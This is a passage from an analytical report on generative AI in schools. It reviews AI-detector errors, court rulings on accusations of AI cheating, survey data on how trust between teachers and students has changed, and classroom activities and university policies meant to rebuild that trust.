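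The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Most students would then be at lower risk than the 55% figure implies, and a few would be at much higher risk. If the detector is reacting to the way a student writes, it can repeat the same mistake on each of her assignments, so five flags may not be far stronger evidence than one, though a teacher might reasonably think they are.

### What happens after an accusation

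A school that suspects a student usually has to decide whether AI use is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. The hypothetical hunch above meets that standard because 54% of the suspects had used AI, though 18 of the 39 were innocent. The other evidence a school considers therefore matters a great deal.

Some evidence is much better than a score. References to books that don't exist are hard to explain innocently. Ali reported in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court cited fabricated references when it upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis. A teacher also has reason to doubt a student who can't explain her own argument, although nerves can cause that too. Drafts and a document's revision history can support a student's account, though they have the weaknesses already described.

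In two university cases decided in early 2026, American judges considered such evidence but did not try to determine for themselves whether the students had used AI.

#### The Minnesota case

In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, took an exam that allowed notes but not AI. All four members of the grading committee suspected he had used AI, and one put the exam questions into a chatbot and found its answers similar to his. According to *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026), Yang denied using AI and chose a formal hearing, where he had an advocate. The panel decided unanimously against him, and the university expelled him.

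The panel relied on the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, not on detection software. It also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony, and concluded that he had permanently destroyed the trust that doctoral students and professors need. On February 2, 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion, finding substantial evidence for the panel's decision and no breach of the university's procedures. A federal court had already dismissed a related suit in October 2025, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*.

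The panel seems to have trusted the graders a little too much, given how badly most readers do in experiments. But the four graders were specialists who knew the subject and could compare the answers with a chatbot's, so they had more to go on than a teacher reading one essay by a stranger. The panel also had other evidence.

#### The Adelphi case

Orion Newby, a freshman with autism at Adelphi University in New York, got a zero for a history essay in November 2024 after Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%. According to his professor, Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant, but denied that AI had written the essay. Newby's parents ran it through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university found against him and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

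The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the university to look into the case and make its own decision. He suggested that Newby tell the university again that he hadn't used AI. Newby appealed, and the official who had issued the original finding rejected the appeal.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial judge annulled Adelphi University's finding against Newby on January 28 and ordered the university to clear his record. She held that the professor's email had undermined the case against him. The university had also denied him an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and let the same official decide the appeal. She didn't rule on whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable.

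The two results are consistent because Yang had months of notice and a full hearing where he could question witnesses, while Newby got very little of either. Courts generally leave academic decisions to universities and ask whether the process was fair and the evidence reasonable. A school that wants its penalties to survive a challenge should therefore worry about its procedures at least as much as its software.

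#### Disputes in high schools

High school students have had less success in court. In 2024, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a better grade for a Hingham High School senior whose teachers said he had used AI on a class project, according to The 74's *Judge rebuffs family’s bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024). A few months later, a Massachusetts family who had sued over similar discipline agreed to drop their claims for good, according to Law360's *Family Dismisses Suit Challenging Punishment in Student AI Cheating Case* (2025).

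Suing is expensive, slow and public. A University of Michigan student who sued over discipline for AI use couldn't keep her name out of the case, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). An appeal within the institution is cheaper and sometimes works. Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work.

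The most relevant recent case for the Harvard report is from Palo Alto, California, where a high school student handed in an essay on *The Crucible* in November 2025. Cartwright gives the family's account in *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated*. The English teacher said that software had flagged the essay as 76% AI, made the student rewrite it and cut his score to 65 out of 100. The family offered drafts, notes, timestamps and the revision history, but the school didn't withdraw the accusation. The family said that after they complained, teachers watched him more closely.

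The family sued for $150,000. Their lawyer said dozens of students had faced false accusations, and the suit alleged that detectors were more likely to flag Asian and male students. No court tested either claim. The student had moved to another school by the time the family dropped the case on September 2, 2026.

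## Whether trust has fallen, and why

Very few students who come under suspicion ever go to court. The Harvard researchers worry mostly about less visible damage, such as when a teacher doubts that a student wrote an essay but never says so. Surveys are the best way to measure how common this is. Depending on the wording, between half and two thirds of American teachers say they doubt whether students' work is their own, or that AI has increased those doubts. Half of high school students say AI in class makes them feel less connected to their teachers. It is much less clear that trust has kept falling since 2023, or that suspicion is the reason.

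### Teachers' trust in students

The most quoted figure comes from *Up in the Air*, by Dwyer and Laird (2024) of the Center for Democracy and Technology. A polling firm surveyed 460 public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 for them between November 28 and December 14, 2023, and 52% agreed that generative AI had made them "more distrustful of whether my students' work is actually theirs."

In August 2023, 62% of 1,005 teachers had agreed with the same statement, according to survey slides from the Center for Democracy and Technology (2023). Half also said AI had made them less excited about students' work because they weren't confident that students had done it themselves. Glazer, the former high school teacher, once couldn't wait to get to school to discuss a student's essay about a family reunion. Last semester, when a college student's paper opened with an astute line, Glazer felt wary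 and spent 15 minutes checking with various tools whether AI had written it.

The statement is an imperfect measure of trust. It is about students' work, and a teacher can doubt an essay while still thinking well of the student. "More distrustful" could describe a teacher who now checks one essay a term or one who now doubts every essay. Teachers also had to remember how much they used to trust students' work. A better test would be to ask teachers the same neutral question before and after ChatGPT's release, such as how often they doubt that a student wrote an essay.

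Dwyer and Laird say distrust had fallen by December. Sampling error would account for at most five or six points of the ten-point drop. But the December sample included 226 math teachers and only 89 English teachers, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Survey Research on Teacher Experiences* (2024). English teachers presumably assign more essays, so a sample with so many math teachers may understate distrust.

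There is another reason to doubt the December sample. In it, 60% of teachers said their school permitted generative AI for schoolwork, nearly double the August figure. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a later publication by the same organization, reports a trend in which the figure for that school year is only 36%. The questions were worded a little differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. It would be unwise to conclude that teachers became more trusting in the fall of 2023.

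For *Hand in Hand*, the organization surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 between June and August 2025. It found that 66% worried about being able to tell whether a student's work was their own. The figure was 78% among teachers who used AI in few or no ways, and 48% among those who used it in many ways. Perhaps using AI makes teachers better at recognizing it, or more relaxed about students using it. Teachers who were already relaxed about it may also have been more likely to start using AI.

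The most recent figure comes from an NPR/Ipsos poll that Glazer cited in August 2026, in which almost 60% of teachers believed AI was eroding trust between educators and students. The poll question is closer to the Harvard report's claim than the earlier questions, but it measures opinion about teachers and students in general. A teacher who gets on well with a class could agree after reading about the problem in the news.

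| When | Who answered | What they agreed with or worried about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1,005 teachers, grades 6–12 | AI has made them more distrustful of whether students' work is theirs | 62% |
| November–December 2023 | 460 teachers, grades 6–12 | The same statement | 52% |
| June–August 2025 | 806 teachers, grades 6–12 | Being able to tell whether a student's work is their own | 66% |
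| Cited in August 2026 | Teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll | AI is eroding trust between educators and students | almost 60% |

These figures don't establish a trend, because the question changed each time after 2023. But they show that doubt about students' work was widespread within a year of ChatGPT's release and that many teachers are still worried.

### Students' connection with teachers

*Hand in Hand* also reports a Center for Democracy and Technology survey of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 from the same summer. Half agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher, and 38% said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they didn't understand something.

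Government Technology reported higher figures from the same organization, 56% and 52%. These match the figures for only about a third of the students, those who said their school used AI in many ways. The table shows how much the answers varied with the amount of AI use that students reported.

| Students' reports of AI use in their classes | Feel less connected to their teacher when using AI in class | Would rather work with AI than a teacher when stuck |
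|---|---|---|
| Few or no uses | 46% | 25% |
| Some uses | 48% | 38% |
| Many uses | 56% | 52% |
| All students | 50% | 38% |

The preference for AI rises steeply with use, but the feeling of disconnection hardly does. Nearly half of the students who reported little or no AI in their classes said that AI in class made them feel less connected. Many of these students can't have had much experience of AI in class, so they were probably giving an opinion about AI rather than describing a change in their own relationships. Students with a formal support plan for a disability were more likely than others to feel less connected (57% versus 46%).

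Among teachers who used AI in many ways, however, 74% told Laird and colleagues that it gave teachers more time to interact directly with students. Students could still feel more distant if a teacher spends that extra time walking around the room while they work with a chatbot. The survey didn't match students with their own teachers, so it can't show whether the teachers who felt they had more time were the ones whose students felt more distant.

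Connection also differs from trust, since a student may feel distant from a strict physics teacher and still trust every grade she gives. *Hand in Hand* comes closest to measuring students' trust with a harsher statement, that a teacher who uses AI in class isn't really doing their job. It found that 49% of students and 50% of parents agreed.

### Where the "50%" figures come from

Rebecca Winthrop, who leads the Center for Universal Education at Brookings, made a stronger claim in an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*. She said that 50% of teachers don't trust that students' work is their own and that 50% of students don't trust their teachers. She gave no source for either figure; with one, they would be excellent evidence that the suspicion is mutual.

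The teachers' half of the claim almost certainly comes from Dwyer and Laird's *Up in the Air*. A Brookings tip sheet for parents, *Trust and learning in the age of AI*, cites it for the finding that more than half of teachers had become more distrustful. The tip sheet dates the finding to 2024 and the publication to 2025, but the survey was in late 2023 and the publication came out in March 2024. So a claim about teachers today seems to rest on 460 teachers surveyed when ChatGPT was a year old. Those teachers also said they had become *more* distrustful, which is weaker than saying that they don't trust students' work.

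The claim about students is harder to trace. *Hand in Hand*, which came out three months before the Brookings study, found that close to 50% of students felt less connected, and a similar share thought a teacher using AI wasn't doing the job. Winthrop may have had one of these results in mind, but neither measures whether students trust their teachers, let alone whether they think teachers use AI secretly. Until a source turns up, the claim that half of students distrust their teachers isn't well enough supported to repeat.

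*A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, the January 2026 study that Winthrop helped lead, doesn't contain the missing figure. It was a "premortem", which means imagining how something could go wrong while there is still time to prevent it. Burns, Winthrop and colleagues interviewed more than 226 students, parents and educators, held focus groups and consultations, and reviewed over 400 articles and studies. Their participants came from 50 countries. The researchers concluded that, for now, AI's risks to children's education overshadow its benefits.

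Lost trust was one of six risks they described. In their interviews, 16% of teachers called it a significant concern, according to Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education*. That is about 19 of the 117 teachers interviewed. The figure is much lower than 52%, but the two don't really conflict, because it is easier to agree with a statement a pollster reads out than to name lost trust as a significant concern in an interview about everything AI might do. Teachers in some of the 50 countries may also have had little contact with AI.

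A premortem is useful for identifying risks but poor at measuring them, and because it asks people to look for harms, this one was likely to find some. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praises the study's breadth but says it doesn't systematically weigh the evidence. The study adds independent support for the idea that teachers and students distrust each other, because people in both groups outside the Harvard interviews described the same thing, but it can't show how often this happens.

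### What students object to

Students who suspect teachers of using AI for lesson plans, grading or recommendation letters are often right, at least about the first two. In *Hand in Hand*, 69% of teachers had used AI to develop curriculum and content in the 2024–25 school year, and 45% had used AI grading tools.

A recommendation letter is probably the worst case, because its value depends on the teacher knowing the student. A student who finds out that a chatbot wrote hers may reasonably wonder whether the teacher had anything to say about her. Grading is similar, because a student who spent a weekend on an essay wants a person to read it. A teacher who accuses students of letting AI do their work also looks hypocritical if AI does the grading.

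Students can take offense even when AI gives them something extra. Winthrop described teachers who let a chatbot comment on essay drafts that they would never have had time to read themselves. The students took this as "a lack of care." If that reaction is common, it isn't enough for teachers to show that their use of AI helps students learn.

According to Piedmont Exedra, the Brookings researchers also found that students trust teachers less when teachers use AI for lesson plans and assignments without telling them. Few students would mind a lesson plan from a textbook, so the objection can't just be that somebody else wrote it. Students are often hiding their own AI use from the same teacher, and it must be galling to discover that the teacher was hiding it too.

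Jiahui Luo interviewed university students for *How does GenAI affect trust in teacher-student relationships?* (2024). The students had to reveal how they worked, for instance by declaring any AI use, while their teachers revealed little about their own work. Luo describes this as a lack of "two-way transparency." Process tracking makes the imbalance worse because it exposes the student's drafting but not the teacher's grading. The study was small and its participants were adults at university, so it can't show how high school students feel, but the same imbalance exists in any school that asks only students to disclose their AI use.

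Students are open to some uses of AI. *Hand in Hand* found that the share of students and parents who called a classroom use of AI a good idea ranged from 39% to 68%, depending on the use. More than 60% of students with disability support plans, and of parents of such students, approved of special education teachers using AI to help develop these plans. That is a little surprising, since the plans are personal and sensitive, but families may care most about getting a good plan on time.

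American adults' support for AI in lesson planning fell from 62% to 49% in a year, according to a poll that Education Week covered in August 2025. Many of those polled had no children at school, so the poll is better evidence about the political climate for teachers than about their students.

### Other reasons trust might have fallen

The Harvard report attributes the loss of trust to suspicion, which it says leads to more suspicion. But trust could also have fallen because students actually cheat more, because they take their questions to chatbots, because teachers use AI themselves, or because relationships were already getting worse. These explanations call for different remedies. A conversation about AI may ease a mistaken suspicion, but if the suspicion is correct, the teacher also has to deal with the cheating.

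#### Actual cheating

In the August 2023 survey, 90% of teachers thought students had, or probably had, used AI for school. About four in ten of these teachers believed that at least one student had used it to write and hand in a paper. Among students who had used AI, 19% said they had done so. The Center for Democracy and Technology presented the two figures side by side under a heading about mistrust, which gives the impression that teachers suspected twice as much cheating as there was.

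The comparison suggests that many teachers in 2023 were too trusting, at least about whether any of their students had handed in an AI-written paper. Of the 1,029 students, 602 had used AI, and 19% of those, or about 11% of all students, had handed in an AI-written paper in some class. A teacher with 100 typical students would have had about 11 who had done this, and almost certainly at least one. If every teacher had known the truth, nearly all of them would have said yes, not four in ten.

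A teacher can underestimate how many students cheat and still suspect the wrong ones. The experiments on teachers' judgment suggest this would happen often.

School rules may also be part of the explanation. In December 2023, 69% of teachers at schools that banned generative AI had become more distrustful, compared with 48% where schools permitted it. This doesn't show that bans cause distrust. Dwyer and Laird find the gap worrying because more teachers at schools with bans also said that students had got into trouble over AI, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

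But 42% of the teachers at schools with bans said students had used AI to write and submit a paper, compared with 30% elsewhere. Their students may have cheated more, which would explain both the distrust and the ban. Or teachers who were already suspicious may have pushed for a ban. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the distrust or the ban came first.

About 15% of the teachers had no school policy or weren't sure of it. The published percentages imply that only around 40% of this group had become more distrustful, a lower share than at schools with either kind of policy. That would be about 70 teachers, too few to rely on. Still, one would expect the opposite if unclear rules were a major cause of distrust, and the result fits the idea that schools write policies after they have had trouble.

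#### Chatbots in place of teachers

A student can grow distant from a teacher even when neither distrusts the other. Students who reported a lot of AI in class were about twice as likely to prefer asking AI as those who reported little, but nobody asked them why. Some may have felt distrusted, but for many, convenience and embarrassment are likelier reasons, since chatbots are available at midnight and don't get angry.

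Winthrop also suggests that chatbots may change how students take criticism. A student who is used to constant praise from a chatbot may find a teacher's honest comments harsh. Winthrop described a university student who told a professor that the professor's grading was wrong and ChatGPT was right. That student had lost trust in the professor's competence. This can happen without cheating or a false accusation, and a promise not to use detectors would not address it.

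#### Teachers' own use of AI

Teachers' AI use could damage trust directly, since about half of students think it means the teacher isn't doing the job. But few teachers report serious trouble from it. In *Hand in Hand*, 10% said that an AI system had damaged their school's trust with the community during the 2024–25 school year. The share was higher among teachers who used AI in many ways, though still below 20%. Teachers may not notice a student's private disappointment, so the damage could be greater than they report.

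This explanation overlaps with the report's, because two-way suspicion includes students suspecting teachers. The two explanations differ when the teacher has openly used AI. A student who knows that software graded her essay no longer has to suspect it, but she may still think less of the teacher.

#### Distrust that came before AI

The Carnegie Foundation's *Another AI Side Effect* describes a feeling that classrooms have become more transactional since the pandemic and that AI is making this worse. In a transactional classroom, students exchange work for grades, and neither they nor their teachers expect much more. Seeing school this way gives students less reason to write their own essays and teachers more reason to doubt that they did.

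If this is right, trust was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Comparing 2019 with 2026 would therefore overstate AI's effect by including the effects of whatever caused the earlier decline. The existing questions can't separate the two causes, because they are about what AI has done to teachers' trust. A teacher whose classes have felt worse since 2020 could easily attribute the change to AI because it is the newest and most obvious explanation.

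### Whether any study follows the same people

None of these surveys can distinguish between the explanations. The Center for Democracy and Technology comes closest, because it has asked about teachers' distrust, school rules and students' AI use over several years. But it reports each year's answers separately and doesn't track how individual teachers or students changed. If half of teachers were distrustful in both 2025 and 2026, the reported figures would be the same whether the same half had stayed distrustful or every teacher had switched between trust and distrust.

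This matters a great deal for the Harvard report because its argument is about how relationships between students and teachers change. A study that followed pairs of students and teachers through a school year could help show whether suspicion or chatbot use comes first. If suspicion comes first, students whose teachers doubt them in October should be asking fewer questions by January than students who were equally talkative in September but were not doubted. If chatbot use comes first, heavy users should grow distant even from teachers who never doubted them.

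There doesn't appear to be a published study like this. The Brookings researchers acknowledged that educators have little rigorous evidence of how AI affects students over time. RAND could fairly easily ask the same panel of teachers the same questions about trust each year. Recruiting their students would be harder, and a panel that started now would have no data from before ChatGPT's release.

### What weaker relationships do to learning

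Winthrop thinks students don't learn as well from teachers they don't trust, because learning depends on taking feedback and risking mistakes in front of someone. In a December 2023 brief, the Center for Democracy and Technology likewise called strong relationships between educators and students imperative for a good learning environment. Researchers have studied this extensively, but nearly all of their work predates generative AI.

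Debora Roorda and colleagues combined 99 studies of students from preschool to high school in *The Influence of Affective Teacher–Student Relationships on Students' School Engagement and Achievement* (2011). Positive relationships with teachers had a correlation of about 0.4 with students' engagement, or involvement in school, but only about 0.16 with their achievement, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The links were generally stronger in the higher grades.

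A correlation of 0.16 is real but small. Of 100 students whose relationships with teachers are better than average, about 55 would be in the top half for achievement, compared with 45 of 100 students whose relationships are worse. For engagement, the figures would be about 63 and 37.

Jeffrey Cornelius-White found a larger average correlation, 0.31, in *Learner-Centered Teacher-Student Relationships Are Effective* (2007), which combined 119 studies. The paper covered a particular style of teaching, including empathy, warmth and encouragement to think, and counted social and emotional results as well as academic ones, so a higher figure isn't surprising. For grades and test scores, 0.16 is the better guide.

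Neither figure shows that good relationships cause learning. Teachers may get on better with students who do well, and a stable home may help a student both do schoolwork and get on with teachers. In a later analysis of 189 studies, Roorda and colleagues found that engagement accounted for part of the link between relationships and achievement, including in the studies that followed students over time. This makes a causal effect more believable because it suggests how one could work, but other differences between the students could still explain the link.

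The research also measured closeness and conflict, not whether a teacher believes a student wrote her own essay. Ana and Mr. Reed might still like each other. If his doubts don't make him cold toward her, the studies give little reason to expect her grades to suffer because of them. Her decision to write badly on purpose would still lower her grades.

If the whole correlation between student-teacher relationships and achievement is causal, and suspicion worsens a student's relationship with her teacher by half a standard deviation, which is a lot, a rough calculation puts the fall in her expected achievement at 0.08 standard deviations. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. In the ALEKS math study, students' odds of a right answer fell by 25%, which on a standard conversion is about twice as large a drop.

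The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the ALEKS figure covers one type of math problem and the half a standard deviation is a guess. But if test scores are what matters, this research makes it hard to argue that suspicion does more harm than students letting AI do their work. There is a stronger case for worrying about suspicion's effect on engagement. Losing half a standard deviation of engagement would take an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 31st, and a student who stops asking questions in tenth grade may have missed a good deal by twelfth.

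## Whether talking about AI rebuilds trust

Tench and colleagues want teachers to talk with their classes about AI, so that a student like Ana has less reason to hide her AI use and Mr. Reed doesn't have to guess at it as much. Researchers have tested a few related ways of building trust, some with good results, but apparently no one has tested the report's five plays.

### From referee to coach

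Tench and colleagues compare teachers with Ted Lasso, the television character who has coached for years and suddenly has to coach a sport he doesn't know. When Lasso loses a player, he cares more about losing the relationship than losing the game. They intend the comparison to reassure teachers that they don't have to become experts on AI.

They break the shift from referee to coach into three changes of approach. One is that teachers should ask instead of assuming, which Tench described to Ofgang as approaching young people with "curiosity and empathy." Mr. Reed did ask Ana a question in October, but "did you have any help?" contained an assumption. If he had asked "What did you do differently this time?", he would have heard about the weekend she spent on *Macbeth*.

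Teachers should also start by asking students about their values, strengths and pressures, not with the technology. A student who uses a chatbot for history because she works every evening has a different problem from one who finds history pointless, and a lesson on how chatbots work would help neither. Finally, teachers should treat AI as a difficulty they share with students. That probably means admitting some uncertainty and their own AI use, which would answer the complaint that only students have to be open about it.

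These approaches are three of eight "mindshifts" from a course on digital well-being that the Center for Digital Thriving already ran. They didn't come out of the survey or the interviews. The Center has since added AI material to the course, according to its *Same Mindshifts, New Questions*. The plays are free, but the 12-hour course is not.

### The five plays

| Play | Problem | When to use it |
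|---|---|---|
| Find Your Feet | Students make choices with AI that feel compromised | At the start of a year, course or unit, or when a class needs a reset |
| Scout the Field | Students hide their AI use | Early, as a warm-up for the others |
| Align on the Line | Many uses fall in a gray area and the rules are unclear | Before a unit or assignment, or after one goes wrong |
| Watch the Replay | Moments with AI pass too quickly for anyone to reflect on them | Any time, but especially after Find Your Feet or Scout the Field |
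| Name the Game | People lack words for how AI is affecting them | Any time |

In Find Your Feet, students sort a deck of values into three columns and may put only three values in the top column. They draw lines from those three to seven ethical questions, such as whether they would still do something if everyone around them knew. In pairs, they compare the questions they ask in everyday life with the ones they ask when using AI. A student who puts independence first may notice that she never thinks about it when using a chatbot.

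Scout the Field is a class activity about secrecy. Students privately write down when or why people feel pressure to hide AI use, post their answers on a wall, and put dot stickers on the ones they recognize. The class then looks for patterns. The Center for Digital Thriving tells teachers to keep the discussion away from catching rule-breakers and from complaints about cheating in other classes, because students who leave feeling more ashamed will hide more.

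Watch the Replay is a more personal activity in which students pick a real occasion when using AI felt complicated and draw a line graph of their feelings over time. They add notes at the peaks and valleys and mark their decisions with stars. After talking about one moment with a partner, each student writes a rule for next time, "when this exact situation happens, I will do this one thing," and sticks it on a laptop. Ana might write that when she doesn't understand a comment on her essay, she will ask Mr. Reed before she asks a chatbot.

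Name the Game is the only play whose handout has a timetable, with a minimum of 30 minutes and an ideal of 60. The teacher reads out three or four invented terms, such as "chatplomacy" for using AI to soften a message. Students then coin two to four terms each, swap them with partners, and collect the best on a board. According to the Center's website, this play builds a shared language before the harder conversations, but it is listed last there.

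Align on the Line is the play most likely to change what happens with the next essay, because it ends in a rule.

### A history class draws its line

Suppose Ana and 23 classmates are about to write a history essay on whether the New Deal ended the Great Depression. Their teacher, Ms. Pratt, first explains that the students will try to reach a decision together, but she will have the last word.

The class brainstorms everything someone *could* do with AI on this essay, so nobody has to say what they have done. Ms. Pratt picks ten uses from the list (the Center recommends 8 to 12) and tries to include some easy cases and plenty of doubtful ones. Each student then places every use on a five-point scale: Totally Fine, Mostly OK, Not Really Sure, Feels Sketchy, Crosses a Line. They compare maps in pairs and then as a class.

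| Use of AI | Most common placement | Class rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a term such as "deficit spending" | Totally Fine | Allowed |
| Find possible sources, which the student then reads | Totally Fine | Allowed |
| Correct spelling and grammar | Totally Fine | Allowed |
| Suggest objections to the student's argument | Mostly OK | Allowed, with a note at the end |
| Turn the student's notes into an outline | Mostly OK | Only after the student has written one |
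| Translate a paragraph the student wrote in Spanish | Not Really Sure | Allowed, with a note at the end |
| Summarize a source the student hasn't read | Not Really Sure | Not allowed |
| Suggest a thesis | Feels Sketchy | Not allowed |
| Rewrite a paragraph in a more academic style | Feels Sketchy | Not allowed |
| Write the essay | Crosses a Line | Not allowed |

The students and Ms. Pratt argue over the outline. Five students call it Totally Fine, nine call it Mostly OK, six aren't sure, three find it sketchy, and one agrees with Ms. Pratt that it crosses a line. The majority say that the notes are their own work and that last year's teacher handed out ready-made outlines anyway. Ms. Pratt replies that the notes are only facts about unemployment and war spending, and that this essay is meant to teach students how to decide which fact comes first.

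They agree that everyone will write an outline in class on Thursday and may then ask a chatbot what the outline is missing. Ms. Pratt has used her veto and explained why, as the Center asks teachers to do. Edutopia quotes two teachers, Jen Stauffer and Jonathan Gold, who also want students to understand why AI is allowed or forbidden. But if Ms. Pratt had overruled the class on seven of the ten uses, the students would have spent a lesson discussing a policy that she mostly decided herself.

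Ms. Pratt posts the finished map where students can see it while they write. It applies to this essay only.

A rule like this can reduce suspicion even if as many students cheat as before. In Mr. Reed's class, a chatbot wrote 18 of the 42 polished essays, or 43%. If the class had agreed that AI could fix grammar, and 40 honest essays had come out polished instead of 24, the chatbot's share would have been 18 of 58, or 31%. Mr. Reed would have less reason to doubt Ana, and she would have no reason to hide the grammar checker, but the 18 chatbot essays would also be harder to find.

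### Tests of the plays and of similar methods

The Center labels the handouts for all five plays "beta version." The handouts don't report any effects on trust, cheating or learning, and there seems to be no published trial of any of the plays. The evidence for them so far is testimony. Molly Josephs, a high school educator, told ABC News that young people who feel heard change "how they show up" in class. Northeastern University's *Grounding Classroom AI Policy in Ethics* describes a comparable exercise, piloted in a single college class, in which students discuss the ethics of their AI policy.

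The best-known experiments on repairing trust between students and teachers are older than ChatGPT. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) starts from a problem rather like Ana's. A student who gets criticism from a teacher can't always tell whether the teacher wants to help or thinks badly of her, and a Black student may also wonder whether the teacher is prejudiced.

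In the first experiment, 44 seventh graders wrote an essay about a personal hero and got it back covered in criticism, with a short note from the teacher. A randomly chosen half got a note saying that the teacher had high expectations and knew they could meet them, an approach called "wise feedback." The rest got a bland note saying the comments were feedback. Among Black students, 17% of those with the bland note chose to revise their essays, compared with about 72% of those who got wise feedback. Among white students, the figures were 62% and 87%. In a second experiment, every student had to revise, and wise feedback led to better final drafts.

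These results are startling for one sentence on a note, but they come from very few students. Each group had about eleven Black students, of whom roughly two revised in one group and eight in the other. Yeager and colleagues later followed up the students in *Loss of Institutional Trust Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Adolescents* (2017) and found that Black students who had received wise feedback got into less trouble the next year and were more likely to attend a four-year college. That would be wonderful if true, but it needs to be repeated in a much larger study before schools count on it.

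In 2006, a team led by Geoffrey Cohen reported that Black seventh graders got better grades after writing briefly about values that mattered to them, an exercise close to the first half of Find Your Feet. In *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation Effects*, Hanselman, Rozek and colleagues (2017) repeated a large trial of the exercise that had found a benefit, using the same procedures in the same place. They found no effect and could rule out all but a small one.

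The most encouraging evidence for the move from referee to coach comes from research on school discipline. Okonofua, Paunesku and Walton (2016) gave middle school math teachers a short online exercise about understanding students who misbehave and maintaining good relationships with them. *Brief Intervention to Encourage Empathic Discipline Cuts Suspension Rates in Half Among Adolescents* covered 31 teachers and 1,682 students. That year, 4.8% of students whose math teachers did the exercise were suspended, compared with 9.6% of other students. Students who had been suspended before also felt more respected by their teachers. A larger trial by Okonofua, Goyer and colleagues (2022), with 66 teachers and 5,822 students, found that a similar exercise cut the gap in suspension rates between Black and Hispanic students and their classmates from 10.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

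Changing teachers' attitudes can change how they treat students, and the finding has held up in at least one larger trial. But teachers usually know which student threw a chair, whereas they often don't know whether a student misused AI at all. An empathy exercise doesn't give them that information.

Align on the Line would be fairly easy to test. A trial could randomly assign half of 40 classes of 25 students to do the play before each major essay, then ask all 1,000 students at the end of the year whether their teacher believes them. Classmates share a teacher, so their answers would tend to be similar and would provide less information than 1,000 independent answers. If a tenth of the variation in trust lies between classes, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 160 classes,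 which is a large study but manageable for a group that has already done a national survey.

### Honor codes

Under an honor code, students promise not to cheat and can often take exams unsupervised. In *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) cites a 2001 review of a decade of research by Donald McCabe, Linda Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield, which found that students at institutions with honor codes reported significantly less cheating. Illingworth takes this as evidence that trust works better than surveillance.

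McCabe's research on honor codes is weaker evidence for trust than Illingworth suggests. Colleges choose whether to have a code and students choose where to apply, so honest students may simply end up at colleges with codes. Codes also don't replace punishment with trust. The University of Virginia's code had expulsion as its only penalty until students voted to soften it in 2022. Daniel Buck cites McCabe's research in favor of enforcement, and it supports his view about as well as it supports Illingworth's.

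Illingworth also cites a large Australian survey in which students who were unhappy with their teaching were more likely to pay someone else to do their work. That fits the Harvard researchers' view of relationships, but students who have stopped trying may also be harder to please.

### What written policies say about trust

The title *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook* implies that a written policy can't do what a conversation can. Illingworth's study is the best evidence on that point, although it is about British universities. Illingworth looked for the AI policies of all 163 UK degree-awarding institutions and found 96 that anyone could read without logging in. Illingworth classed 86% of these as mainly educational because they used words like "learning" and "support" far more often than words like "misconduct" and "penalty."

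Illingworth then read 19 of the policies closely and decided that the keywords had been misleading for 12. Loughborough University's policy, for instance, includes language about honesty and good scholarship, but its four steps are to save the AI's output, write an acknowledgment, describe the use and reference the tool. These steps give students records they could use in a misconduct hearing. Hauck (2026), in *From compliance to critical AI literacy*, thinks this finding should unsettle anyone responsible for such guidance.

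None of the 19 policies includes a statement that the university trusts its students. Most make trust conditional on students declaring their AI use, keeping evidence and submitting to checks. The University of Liverpool warns that a student who refuses to declare "may be attempting to hide" that the work isn't their own. Under a policy like that, Ana's silence about her chatbot would count against her, whatever she had used it for.

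Where a university keeps its AI policy also seems to matter. Of the seven policies kept mainly within misconduct rules, Illingworth classed six as focused on detection. The exception was Durham University's policy for a partnership with theological colleges. It separates misconduct from merely unwise behavior and includes an instruction for teachers to respect students who would rather not use AI. Students who feel pushed into using AI would presumably welcome that instruction.

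Illingworth coded all 19 policies alone and picked them for variety, so the proportions don't describe British universities in general. The lack of a sentence expressing trust is also weak evidence of distrust, because many teachers trust their students without saying so. Illingworth accepts that some of the policies show trust through the way they work.

Still, Illingworth would like universities to write the sentence down. That would be easy, but students might not believe it next to four paragraphs about penalties. In the wise feedback experiments, teachers expressed confidence in a student alongside detailed criticism of that student's own essay, so the confidence was clearly about that student. A policy can't address one student's work in this way, and a class discussion mostly can't either. None of the Center's handouts has the teacher tell students that she trusts them.

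Conversation clearly helps people find out what they disagree about. *How to Write an AI Policy Worth Having* (Illingworth, 2026) describes drafting AI rules in 2023 with more than 80 volunteers for a journal of science and poetry. Some wanted to ban AI from poems entirely. Nobody had predicted the disagreement over poets writing in a second or third language, who might reasonably use AI to check a word, and it came up only because someone asked. The policy also promised periodic reviews but set no date, and none has taken place. A class that sets new AI rules for each big assignment avoids that problem.

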